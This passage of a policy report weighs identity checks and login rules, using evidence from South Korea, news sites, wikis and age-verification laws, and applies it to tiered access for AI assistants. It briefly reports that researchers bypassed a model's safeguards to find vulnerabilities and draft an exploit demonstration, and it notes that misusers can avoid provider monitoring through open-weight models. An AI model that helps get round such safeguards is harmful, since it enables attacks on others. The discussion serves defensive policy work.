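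Neither comparison is strong evidence of causation. Cho and Kwon assume that sites kept or dropped the check more or less at random, but sites with a history of vicious comments may have had more reason to keep it. With only five sites in the verified group, one unusually hostile readership could also distort the result. And people chose whether to show their profiles, so those planning to insult someone may have hidden theirs. Still, the results make it hard to argue that people will be civil just because the service knows their names.

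### The Nate and Cyworld breach

In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, both owned by SK Communications. South Korea had about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and resident registration numbers. At the time, it was almost impossible to get a new registration number.

The real-name law was only partly to blame. Large sites had collected registration numbers before the law, and the regulator exempted social networks from it. But the law required many other sites to collect the numbers too, and barred them from deleting the information while a post was still up.

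Such a theft also makes identity checks less reliable. Most sites verified people by details such as a name and registration number, so someone with a stolen list could post under another person's identity. The verified name would then lead investigators to an innocent person, who might have trouble proving they hadn't written the post.

In December 2011 the regulator announced plans to abolish the law.

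### Why the court struck the law down

The Constitutional Court acted first, unanimously ruling the law unconstitutional on 23 August 2012. Three people who had been unable to comment anonymously on sites including YouTube had challenged it, as had Media Today, an online news company.

The court agreed that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim and that people who knew they could be identified might be more careful. But it found that the state had less intrusive ways to prevent abuse. Police could often trace a poster through an IP address, sites could remove or temporarily block illegal posts, and victims could sue. An abuser might avoid being traced by using someone else's computer, but could also get around the real-name rule by using someone else's name and registration number.

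The judges also objected to how many people the law affected. They said it treated all citizens as potential wrongdoers because of a few, and that people who were unsure what was illegal might decide to say nothing. Foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no registration number often couldn't post. The court also said that collecting so much information made leaks and misuse more likely, though it didn't name the Nate and Cyworld breach.

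Finally, the court doubted that the law worked. The regulator itself had submitted research that gave no evidence of a significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. The court also said that the law drove South Koreans to foreign websites, an example of displacement, in which users move to another service to avoid a restriction. The decision gives no figures for displacement, but exempting social networks must have made it easier.

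The ruling didn't end all real-name rules in South Korea. The court later voted five to four to uphold a similar requirement for message boards run by public institutions, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

### The Huffington Post's two changes

The Huffington Post, an American news site, changed its rules for commenters twice in six months. Before the changes, people could easily create new names, so someone the moderators blocked could return under another one. In December 2013 the site began requiring new users to link a Facebook account. They could still post under a nickname, but it became a lasting pseudonym. In June 2014 the site moved its comments to Facebook, which displayed people's Facebook names and pictures.

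Fredheim, Moore and Naughton studied the first change using 42 million comments on 55,000 articles. The abstract of their 2015 paper, reproduced in Slaw's *Do Real Names Lead to Civility?*, describes fewer comments overall and a shift from political topics to blander ones. Comments also became more civil among people who were active both before and after the change, so the improvement wasn't just a result of the worst offenders leaving. *Online anonymity* (Moore, 2021), a later summary, explains that the study used swear words and offensive terms as a crude measure of civility.

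*Deliberation and Identity Rules* (Moore, Fredheim and colleagues, 2020) compared all three periods. It scored comments for "cognitive complexity", a measure of how much the wording resembles careful argument. Long words and words such as "because" and "perhaps" raise the score, and words such as "absolutely" lower it. The score doesn't measure abuse, since abusive comments can also contain long words.

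Among 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change, the score rose by 0.24. For comparison, an earlier study found a gap of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament. When comments moved to Facebook and displayed names, the score fell but stayed above its original level. Comments were most civil under lasting pseudonyms and less civil on Facebook, according to *The Impact of Commenting Systems on Civility*, Bruns's (2016) notes on a conference talk about the project. Insults aimed at women fell by more than the average during the pseudonymous period.

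The result for the second change rests on only 8,805 people, because the researchers could follow someone onto Facebook only if that person already used a Facebook picture on the Huffington Post. These people were already showing part of their Facebook identity, so having their names more exposed may not explain why their comments got worse. Moore suggests that people write differently when their Facebook friends may be reading as well as other commenters. Someone might want to impress friends more than persuade a stranger.

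This is better evidence of cause than most comparisons of different sites, because it follows the same people through a sudden change. The result for the first change held up when the researchers looked at fewer months on either side. But the study had no similar site without the change for comparison, so something else that happened at the same time, such as stricter moderation, could have contributed. The first change also made nicknames harder to replace and easier to trace, and the study can't separate these effects. A service that wants lasting pseudonyms may not need to know anyone's legal name.

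The number of comments in 2014 and 2015 was only a fraction of what it had been in 2013. Moore and colleagues consider this drop a sign of success, because the first change removed fake accounts and made it harder for blocked users to return. But honest people who had no Facebook account, or didn't want to connect it, would also have disappeared from the figures.

### Abuse under real names

Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) examined 532,197 comments posted over three years on 1,612 petitions on a German website. In these waves of public outrage, commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. The researchers argue that people who attack a politician or company often believe they are enforcing a moral rule and want to be seen doing it.

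The study challenges the idea that people always see exposure as a penalty. For this kind of aggression, the "penalty" in the formula above may be public approval. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, a review of the research, similarly argues that the effects of anonymity depend on a community's norms and on how it moderates content. But commenters in the study chose whether to display their names, so it doesn't show that displaying a name makes people aggressive. The angriest may have signed because a named complaint carries more weight. The study also doesn't test what a compulsory rule would do to abuse or participation.

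Twitter said that identity checks would probably not have prevented the racist abuse users sent to England players after the Euro 2020 football final, because 99% of the account owners it suspended were identifiable (The Independent, *Twitter reveals scale of racism after Euro 2020 final*). The company, which reviewed its data in *Combatting online racist abuse*, had removed 1,622 abusive tweets during the match and the following 24 hours, and 1,961 within three days (Irish Examiner, *Twitter issues update on response to Euro 2020 final racist abuse*).

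That conclusion depends on what "identifiable" means. The police may be able to identify an account's owner from a phone number, even if the owner has never shown anyone an ID and feels anonymous. That person might behave differently after uploading a passport.

The 99% figure also has to be compared with the share of all Twitter accounts that were identifiable. If that share was 99%, abusers were as likely to be identifiable as anyone else. If it was 99.9%, unidentifiable accounts made up 0.1% of users but 1% of abusers, so they were about ten times as likely to be abusive. Twitter's figure shows that most of the abusers it caught had left some trace of who they were and that this hadn't stopped them, but it can't show how many others were deterred or how many honest users an ID check would have driven away.

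### Registration on Chinese social media

In 2012, China introduced real-name registration for Twitter-like microblogs, the largest of which was Sina Weibo. Academics and industry analysts feared a chilling effect on free expression, according to the CECC's *Chinese Authorities Implement Real Name Microblog Regulations*. GISWatch reports that Sina's chief executive warned the requirement could reduce activity on the site and said more than 40% of new users had failed verification. Some may have entered false details, while others may have been honest people whom the system couldn't match. A provider considering ID checks would need to know how many users fall into each group.

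For *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China* (2013), Fu, Chan and Chau collected 111 million posts from the first half of 2012. They found that real-name registration might have stopped some people from writing about social and political subjects. The study focused mainly on censorship, so it doesn't show whether personal abuse fell.

The silence is also hard to attribute to registration alone. The fall of the politician Bo Xilai caused a sensation that spring, and deletions of Weibo posts peaked in March. People may have avoided politics because they had registered, because they saw other people's posts disappear, or both. Companies also had some control over how the rule worked in practice, according to *Managing the micro-self*, which draws on 22 interviews with users and Weibo editors. Its findings contradict the popular picture of users as either obedient or defiant.

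In 2022 Weibo began showing users' locations publicly, and on 28 April it extended the labels to all posts and comments without warning. Officials presented the policy as protection against misinformation and foreign interference. According to *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025), the policy didn't deter criticism from abroad, but it did inflame divisions between regions and could silence people. Exposure can evidently harm users even when nobody knows their names. Because the change was sudden, researchers could compare activity just before and after it, which makes this better evidence of cause than the 2012 study, although other news that week could still have affected the results.

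Two studies of a later national real-name rule, from 2017, reached different results. In *The Impact of Anonymity*, Li and Hui used 1.9 million posts from three forums to study piracy, which is closer to deliberate misuse than rudeness is. Piracy fell very briefly, then rose above its earlier level. Perhaps people were cautious until they noticed that nobody was being punished, though this wouldn't explain why piracy ended up higher than before.

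The other study, *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media*, compared two investment platforms that introduced verification at different times. Information quality improved on the platform that had adopted verification, relative to the one that hadn't yet. This design can separate the effect of the rule from changes that affected both platforms, such as a rising stock market. People who post misleading claims about shares may have reason to fear regulators or angry investors, so a traceable name could matter more there than on a forum where the police seldom look for pirates.

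## What account requirements changed on other services

An assistant's login page usually asks for an email address or phone number and accepts any name, so the closest parallel is a website that requires an account but doesn't check who people are. Wikis, which are websites that visitors can edit, provide the best evidence because they keep a public record of nearly every edit. Researchers can use it to count both the vandalism and the useful edits that an account rule prevented.

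### 136 wikis that began requiring accounts

People without accounts commit as much as 97% of the vandalism on Wikipedia, and some of its editors have repeatedly proposed making everyone register. But that figure doesn't show how many good edits such a rule would prevent. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) measured how requiring accounts affected both vandalism and good edits on 136 wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom), which cover subjects such as video games and television shows.

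Each wiki had started requiring an account to edit, on its own date and apparently without warning. Hill and Shaw compared activity in the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing for any existing trend. They counted an edit as bad if another user later undid it completely. The table gives their estimates for a typical wiki.

| Per week | Before | After | Change | 95% confidence interval |
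|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edits | 44 | 10 | −77% | −83% to −69% |
| Edits that survived | 617 | 409 | −34% | −45% to −21% |
| New contributors with accounts | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% | +9% to +37% |

The rule prevented about 34 bad edits and 208 good ones a week, or six good edits for every bad one. The share of edits that were bad fell from 6.7% to 2.4%, but that measure doesn't count the good edits lost. An assistant's provider could likewise overlook lost legitimate use if it judged a login rule only by the share of conversations that were misuse.

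The rise in new contributors is the least reliable result. It was no longer statistically significant when Hill and Shaw left out the largest wikis, and the number of new contributors fell on more wikis than it rose on.

People who already had accounts also made about 37% fewer surviving edits, even though they could still edit as before. Hill and Shaw think this happened because guests' edits prompt regular contributors to respond. Guests' chats with an assistant are private, so requiring accounts should not reduce existing account holders' use of an assistant in this way.

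The wikis' administrators probably helped decide when to introduce the account requirement, which weakens the evidence. They may have acted during a wave of vandalism that would have passed anyway, and the study had no similar wikis without the requirement for comparison. The effects also varied a lot, with surviving edits falling on 86 wikis and rising on 50.

Hill and Shaw conclude that most communities should keep guest editing, but they accept that the balance could change if each bad act were extremely damaging. That exception matters for assistants because a provider can't take back working malware the way anyone can undo vandalism on a wiki in seconds.

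### Two Wikipedias that tried it

Portuguese Wikipedia's editors voted to require accounts for editing from 4 October 2020. In its *Impact report for Login Required Experiment on Portuguese Wikipedia*, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, compares the following nine months with the same months a year earlier. Edits undone within 48 hours fell by 44–47%. Surviving edits, excluding those by bots, were 0.9% lower in the first three months, 2% higher in the next three and 6% higher in the last three. The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's community newspaper, observed that this doesn't quite match Hill and Shaw's findings.

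The account requirement may have reduced editing by more than these figures show. In the first three months, activity across all Wikipedias rose by 13.5%. If Portuguese Wikipedia would otherwise have grown as fast, it lost about 13% of its surviving edits in that period. The foundation's forecast showed no statistically significant loss, but the foundation also warned against treating the results from one wiki as decisive.

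Persian Wikipedia required an account only for editing articles, for six months from October 2021. By the eighth week, the number of edits that other users undid had fallen 45% and the number that survived had fallen by almost a fifth, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Measure impact of requiring login to edit articles on Persian Wikipedia* (2021). The number of new accounts hardly changed, from 1,778 a week to 1,785. These figures compare single weeks, so they are less reliable than the Portuguese ones, and one volunteer thought reverts had started falling shortly before the restriction.

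Volunteers discussed why more people hadn't registered. On Portuguese Wikipedia, the edit button took guests straight to the login page, where a banner explained the rule. Persian Wikipedia told guests they could suggest changes on an article's discussion page, but one volunteer saw no clear increase there either and concluded that guests had given up. The design of a login page may therefore affect how many honest users a provider loses.

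### Editors who hide their addresses

Some people do more to stay anonymous than an ordinary guest does, such as using Tor, a network that routes traffic through several volunteers' computers so that websites receive the last computer's address instead of the user's. Wikipedia tries to block edits made through Tor, but for years the block was unreliable. Tran, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, found 11,363 edits that got through between 2007 and 2018.

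Other users undid 41% of the Tor edits to articles, compared with 30% of edits by ordinary guests, 35% of first edits from new accounts and 5.5% of edits by more experienced account holders. Some of the users who undid edits may have distrusted anything that came from Tor, so the researchers had people rate edits without seeing who had made them. These raters judged 70% of the Tor edits harmless, compared with 72% for ordinary guests and 65% for first-time account holders.

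An editor's experience evidently mattered much more than whether they had hidden their IP address or opened an account. This supports treating an assistant's new account holders much like guests. But the Tor edits are a biased sample because they come only from people who got past the block, and lifting it might attract different people.

Tor users did stand out for breaking one Wikipedia rule, which forbids an editor to undo changes to the same page more than three times in 24 hours. Tran and colleagues found 30 violations from single Tor addresses, and 102 possible ones when they counted all Tor addresses together. They found only 13 across the three comparison groups, using a somewhat different search. Switching addresses gets around this rule in the same way that clearing a cookie gets around a rate limit. Most Tor users weren't doing this, as *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions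 to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) also suggests by finding that many of their contributions fitted Wikipedia's norms.

### Temporary accounts

Wikipedia used to publish the IP address of anyone who edited without logging in. It now gives them a temporary account, a pseudonym that links the edits made from one browser. Most people see only the pseudonym, but administrators and some trusted users can look up the address, according to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page. English Wikipedia adopted the system on 4 November 2025.

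The Wikimedia Foundation's *Analyzing the roll-out of temp accounts on major pilots* covers 18 wikis that switched to temporary accounts in June 2025. It compares the 30 days before the switch with the 30 days after, and with the same periods in earlier years. There was no significant change in registrations, edits, the share of guests' edits that were undone or the total number of blocks.

The share of blocks placed on network addresses fell from 46.3% before the change to 20.4% after it. Over the same weeks a year earlier, it fell only from 37.8% to 32.6%. Blocking a temporary account is less likely than blocking an address to shut out other people on the same connection, so the shift probably helps honest guests.

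The latest results, in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis*, are similar for English and Spanish Wikipedia, the media library Commons and the database Wikidata. Registrations, edits and total blocks again showed no significant change, while the share of blocks placed on network addresses fell.

These results suggest that a service can hide guests' addresses from most of its moderators without an obvious rise in abuse. But a month is a short period, and the number of blocks doesn't show how much abuse moderators missed. Some English Wikipedia editors complained that temporary accounts made the site harder to police. The Wikimedia Foundation's *We 4.8.3 cont'd Post-TA enwiki Sentiment Survey* (2026) collected 676 responses on the question, but the foundation initially shared the results only internally. It has also experimented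 with limits on how fast people can create temporary accounts, since anyone can replace a temporary account, just as they can a cookie.

### Private reading and searching

Asking an assistant about a symptom or a debt is more like looking something up than posting a comment. People may do less of it if they think someone is watching. Edward Snowden's revelations in June 2013 about the extent of American internet surveillance let researchers test this.

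Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell from about 3 million to 2.2 million within two months. But views had been that low before, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest temporarily. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in several countries and found a small fall in searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Google's data show only the relative popularity of searches, not how many people stopped searching.

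Both studies concern fear of a spy agency, not login requirements. Many of the people affected may already have been logged in to Google. The studies show that feeling watched can lead people to avoid lawful private reading, but they don't indicate how many would avoid an assistant that required an account.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment, reported in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*. They told 1,635 adults that they had to prove their age before watching clips from R-rated films. The age-checking service, "AgeGuardian", was fake and sent no IDs or photographs to the researchers.

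| Check | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Age estimate from an email address | 86% |
| Age estimate from a photograph of the face | 51% |
| Government ID | 23–27% |
| Government ID with a check that the person is present | 18% |

Promising to use the ID only for the age check, or to delete it afterwards, made no significant difference. The gap between 86% and about 25% is strong evidence that an ID check loses many more honest people than an email check does. The exact figures may not apply to assistants, because people had no reason to trust AgeGuardian and a film clip is easier to give up than help with a tax return. But everyone had already given the researchers an email address, so the 86% may be too high for a service that asks for one for the first time.

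### Where people go instead

Since 2023, about half of US states have passed laws that make pornography sites check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked access in most of those states, while its two biggest rivals ignored the laws. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in states with these laws to a weighted combination of states without them.

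After three months, searches for the main site that complied had fallen 51%, while searches for the main site that didn't had risen 48.1% and searches for VPNs had risen 23.6%. Lang and colleagues published their predictions in advance, and the results held up across thousands of variations of the analysis. But the percentages have different baselines, so they don't measure how much of the lost traffic moved. VPNs also change the location Google records for a search, which may make the fall look larger than it was.

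Brown, Davis and Pope avoided both problems in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (2026) by using browsing records from software on the devices of about 550,000 panel members. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top adult sites, about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws. Of the 50 hours on sites that complied, about 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to sites that ignored the laws, and 10 stopped, so about 80% of the affected viewing continued.

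The panel contained only adults, and its software couldn't record private browsing. Most of the effect came from Pornhub blocking whole states, which left visitors no chance to prove their age. A login page gives people an easier way to stay, so it should cause less displacement.

Closing a service can also fail to stop people committed to a harmful activity. MrDeepfakes, a site for fake sexual images of real people, shut down in 2025. Three other sites recorded more posts and contributors during a one-year study than MrDeepfakes had in its seven years, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). The closure didn't end the trade, though better image generators might have caused growth even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

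People who misuse assistants can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. No provider reads the prompts when models are run this way, so a login rule could leave some misuse unmonitored.

Suppose 1,000 guests a month try to misuse an assistant and monitoring stops 60% of them, so 400 succeed. After the provider requires a login, 600 of them open accounts, 200 give up and 200 switch to an open-weight model. (These shares loosely follow Brown and colleagues' results.) If account histories let the provider stop 70% of those who stay, 180 of them succeed, and the provider's own records would show a fall from 400 to 180. But if the open-weight model works equally well for the 200 who switched, they all succeed too, and the total is 380.

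If the open-weight model could do the job for only half of the people who switched, the total would be 280. If it worked for all of them and accounts didn't improve monitoring, the total would rise to 440. A login rule therefore does the most good where the provider's model is much more capable than any model people can download, and where linking conversations helps catch misuse.

Honest guests can also move to other services, which may be less safe. In its own analysis of the age-check laws, the Phoenix Center (2025) warned that some VPNs, especially free ones, pose serious privacy and security risks. Similarly, someone who won't open an account with a provider might end up using an unauthorised relay whose operator reads every prompt.

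### What carries over to assistants

Extra steps put off honest people, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI assistants. It appeared on most of the wikis and in the age-check experiment, and it doesn't depend on having an audience. The size of the loss is much less certain. Someone who wants help with a letter has more to gain from opening an account than someone correcting a comma on a wiki. An assistant that required an email login might therefore lose a smaller share of its honest use than the wikis did, except among people with sensitive questions.

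Requiring accounts for AI assistants would probably cause a fall as large as the one in vandalism only for casual misuse. Many vandals act on a whim and want other people to see the result, so a small obstacle can be enough to stop them. People who try jailbreaks for fun may behave the same way. A fraudster who expects to make thousands of dollars won't be put off by a form, or by paying 20 cents for a verified phone number.

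Bad edits to a wiki are also easy to detect, because other users see and undo them. The victim of a phishing email written by an assistant may never know where the email came from, and the provider may never hear about the victim. Even if a login rule reduced harm from assistants as much as it reduced vandalism on wikis, the provider would find the reduction much harder to detect.

The results for Tor and temporary accounts apply less fully to AI assistants. They give a provider little reason to treat everyone who hides their IP address as a misuser, and they suggest that moderators can often do their work with only a pseudonym. But they come from a site where every contribution is open to inspection, so they can't show how much private misuse would go undetected if users could easily replace their pseudonyms.

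### A trial of a login rule

A provider could settle much of this with the trial mentioned earlier, in which a random half of visitors must log in. Wikipedia has run a milder version, which only prompted people to sign up before editing. According to Walling (2014), the prompt tripled registrations on English and German Wikipedia but cut logged-out edits by about 25%. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Asking anonymous editors to register* suggests that some logged-out editors may have thought registration was compulsory.

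Wording may explain some of that loss. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Scale updated logged-out edit warning on mobile to all wikis* (2026) reports that a friendlier message for mobile users increased account creation by 27%, with no significant change in the rate of constructive edits. An assistant's provider could add a third group that sees an optional prompt with an obvious button for continuing as a guest.

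The provider would have to keep each person in the group they were first assigned to. If it used cookies for this, anyone sent to the login page could open a private window and perhaps get guest access. Assigning whole network addresses or towns to groups would reduce this problem, but would require more visitors because people in the same place tend to be alike.

For each group, the provider should record:

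- how many visitors have at least one conversation, and how many return within a month
- how many honest conversations they have, including those on sensitive subjects such as health, debt and domestic violence
- how many people misuse the assistant, and how serious the misuse is
- how many honest users it blocks or bans by mistake
- where people who leave say they went, from a short survey

An experiment that requires only one group to log in should divide each group's total by everyone assigned to that group, including people who leave at the login page. Reviewers should judge conversations from both groups without seeing account history. If they could link a person's conversations only in the login group, they would find more misuse there even if the true amount were the same.

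The loss of honest use would be easy to measure. If half of guests normally start a conversation, about 39,000 visitors in each group would be enough to detect a fall of one percentage point. Serious misuse is so rare that it requires far more people. When *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of visitors who misuse the assistant in the two groups, the number needed in each is roughly

7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

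The value 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The table assumes that one guest in 100,000 is a serious misuser, as in the earlier example, and that reviewers find every misuser.

| Effect of the login rule | Visitors needed in each group | Misusers among guests | Misusers in login group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the number of misusers | 4.7 million | 47 | 24 |
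| Cuts it by 20% | 35 million | 353 | 283 |
| Cuts it by 10% | 149 million | 1,491 | 1,342 |

If reviewers found only half the misusers, each group would have to be twice as large. If they also wrongly classed one in 100,000 honest visitors in each group as a misuser, detecting a halving of misuse would take 11 million visitors per group instead of 4.7 million. Damaging edits are much more common, so Tran and colleagues calculated that they needed only 850 edits per group to detect a difference of seven percentage points.

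A smaller provider could study a more common kind of misuse, such as requests for scam messages. If one visitor in 1,000 made such a request, the provider could detect a 20% fall in that rate with about 353,000 visitors in each group. But the people who stop asking may be bored teenagers, so the result wouldn't show how professional criminals respond.

The trial should also run for several months. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Analyze the impact of WE1.8 account creation improvements on registration rates* (2026) notes that its tests on a subset of users don't capture the effect of a full rollout. This problem is worse for an assistant with misusers, because a relay operator can keep trying until it gets in while half of all visitors still have guest access. Once everyone needs a login, the operator has a reason to start buying accounts.

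## Matching identity checks to capability

If a whole assistant requires a login, someone who needs help with a tax form must pass the same check as someone who wants to find security holes in a bank's software. A provider can instead set identity levels, which determine how much a user must prove before using each feature. The lowest level requires no proof, and the highest requires the user to belong to an organisation that the provider has vetted.

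### How to set a level

Identity check levels should apply to features rather than whole models, because a model can be safe or dangerous depending on its safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to all customers, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

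The provider should estimate how much harm each feature enables beyond what people can already do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which also work for features: how far it takes people beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attacker has to add, and how easily people can get it.

The provider then has to work out what the harm depends on. If it depends on volume, as with bulk scam messages, the provider needs an identifier that is hard to replace. If it depends on persistence, as with spyware built over many conversations, a pseudonym is enough. When a feature supplies skills that most people lack, and attackers and defenders might use it in the same way, the provider may need to know who the user is and where they work. If hardly anyone has a good reason to make a request, the model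 should refuse it whoever asks.

Finally, the provider chooses the weakest check that changes the outcome. A check is worth adding when

*M* × *s* × *H* > *N* × *e* × *V*

On the left, *M* is the number of people who try to misuse the feature, *s* is the share of them the check stops, and *H* is the extra harm each would have done. On the right, *N* is the number of honest users, *e* is the share who leave or fail the check, and *V* is what the feature is worth to each of them.

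Suppose 10 million honest guests each get $2 of value a month from basic chat, and 10,000 people a month try to misuse it. In the age-check experiment, 14% of people didn't complete the email check. If requiring a login drives away the same share of honest guests, those guests lose $2.8 million of value a month. If the login also stops 20% of the misusers, or 2,000 people, it is worthwhile only if they would have done an average of at least $1,400 of extra harm each. That seems unlikely for people who could write the same phishing email with another chatbot.

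A government ID check would be less cost-effective than the login. If it drove away 75% of guests and stopped half the misusers, it would stop 3,000 more misusers than the login and cost $12.2 million more, or about $4,100 for each additional misuser stopped.

Now suppose the feature is a tool for finding software vulnerabilities, worth $500 a month to each of 20,000 security workers, and that 200 people try to misuse it. Security workers have more reason to put up with an ID check than people who want to watch a film clip, so assume the check excludes only a quarter of them. Those 5,000 workers lose $2.5 million a month in total. If the check also stops half the misusers, it is worthwhile when those 100 people would each have done more than $25,000 of harm a month, and a single ransomware attack can easily do that much.

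All these inputs are assumptions, and *s* is the hardest to estimate because it has to leave out people who get past the check or do the same thing elsewhere.

### From guest chat to biology tools

The table applies this method to eight features. Its entries are judgements, and a provider with good data on misuse might reasonably change some of them.

| Feature | What the harm depends on | Weakest check likely to help | Honest users it would exclude |
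|---|---|---|---|
| Basic text chat | Mostly volume | None beyond a limit per browser and network address | Some people on heavily shared addresses |
| Thousands of messages a day | Volume | An account with a phone number or card, and a low starting limit | People with no phone or card of their own |
| Agents that work for hours on code or websites | Persistence | A lasting account, with no legal name | People who can't risk a saved history |
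| Romantic or sexual role play | The user's age | An age check | Adults who have no ID or won't show it |
| Sexual images of real people | A single image | None; block it for everyone | None |
| Finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware | Added skill and the user's purpose | Government ID and a well-protected account | Teenagers, people without ID, people in unsupported countries |
| Writing working exploits | The same, with greater potential harm | Membership of a vetted organisation | Freelancers, students, small charities |
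| Advanced work on pathogens | The user's purpose, which the text may not reveal | A vetted institution and project | Independent and retired scientists, laboratories in excluded countries |

A stronger identity check isn't always better. When xAI limited Grok's image editing to subscribers, a traceable subscriber could still humiliate someone with one picture. Blocking humiliating edits for everyone addresses the harm directly and excludes nobody from the rest of the service.

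The levels also have to change over time. If people can download a model that finds vulnerabilities just as well, *H* falls towards zero, and the check mostly inconveniences defenders. Providers should therefore review their levels whenever they release a new model or a strong open-weight model appears.

### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI introduced ID checks for developers in April 2025. An organisation that wanted the most advanced models had to submit a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation at a time, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

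OpenAI's current rules, *API Organization Verification*, separate identity checks from business checks, though some features require both. For the identity check, a person photographs an original ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. For the business check, OpenAI may ask for a registration or tax number and official documents, and may compare them with public records.

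In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes some of its models' refusals for approved security workers. It is now part of a product called Daybreak, and in August OpenAI divided it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers work such as malware analysis and testing fixes. Daybreak Red covers more advanced security testing and includes models trained specifically for cybersecurity.

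Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red, which OpenAI reserves for approved businesses. An organisation with Red still needs separate approval for the strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, and must send its requests from approved network addresses. OpenAI's levels therefore resemble the lower rows of the table, which also exclude freelancers from the most powerful tools.

Since September 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that holds a cryptographic key nobody can copy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the deadline as 1 September, but OpenAI's help page lists 1 October for existing members, so OpenAI may have given them more time. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT but go back to its standard safeguards.

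The key makes an approved account harder to steal or share, but it doesn't prove who the user is. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* notes that a criminal could still steal a logged-in session if users don't have to present the key for every request. Forrester also warns that keys are awkward for people with poor eyesight or limited dexterity, and may be unavailable in some countries.

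OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the extra checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic started asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says a request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. It doesn't list the capabilities, so users can't tell in advance which features will require ID.

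Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic decides how Persona may use them and how long it keeps them. Anthropic's staff can look at the records when they need to, for instance to review an appeal, but Anthropic doesn't store its own copies or train models on them.

| Check | What the user provides | Who holds the ID images | What happens after a failure |
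|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Photo ID, perhaps a selfie; business records for some features | Not specified in the instructions | Existing access continues; staff can't override the result; retries or appeals only if the notice offers them |
| Daybreak Blue for individuals | ID check, paid plan, hardware key | Not specified in the instructions | Standard access continues; another attempt only if offered; support staff can't override the result |
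| Claude ID check | Photo ID, perhaps a live selfie; company details for organisations | Persona | Several attempts, then a help form; a separate appeal form for banned accounts |

Neither company accepts digital driving licences, photocopies or student cards. Users of OpenAI's developer forum have described problems even with valid documents. In *Organization could not be verified*, someone who paid $200 for the service reported that a passport, a driving licence and a national ID card had all failed. Another user in the same thread was locked out after two attempts with a valid ID. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asked whether a Russian passport would disqualify its holder even outside Russia. People seldom post about successful checks, so these posts can't show how common failures are.

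Claude is also for adults only. Most users confirm at sign-up that they are 18 or over, which a 15-year-old can do too. An ID check would enforce the rule much better, but at the completion rates in the age-check experiment it would turn away about three adults in four. ChatGPT accepts teenagers, but OpenAI denies Daybreak access to anyone whose ID shows they are under 18.

### The June 2026 directive

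Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a US government order to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", the company suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The order was reportedly the first export control aimed at particular AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

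The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass added little to what attackers could already do. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that conclusion, although government testers also judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

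On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but its letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, though Mythos 5 was still available only to approved organisations. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

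The episode shows that a provider can require accounts and still not know its users' nationality. Everyone on Claude's website has an account, but a foreign student in Ohio may have an American phone number, address and bank card. Many driving licences don't show citizenship either. A passport does, though some people have two. A provider may also know a corporate customer well without knowing the nationality of its staff.

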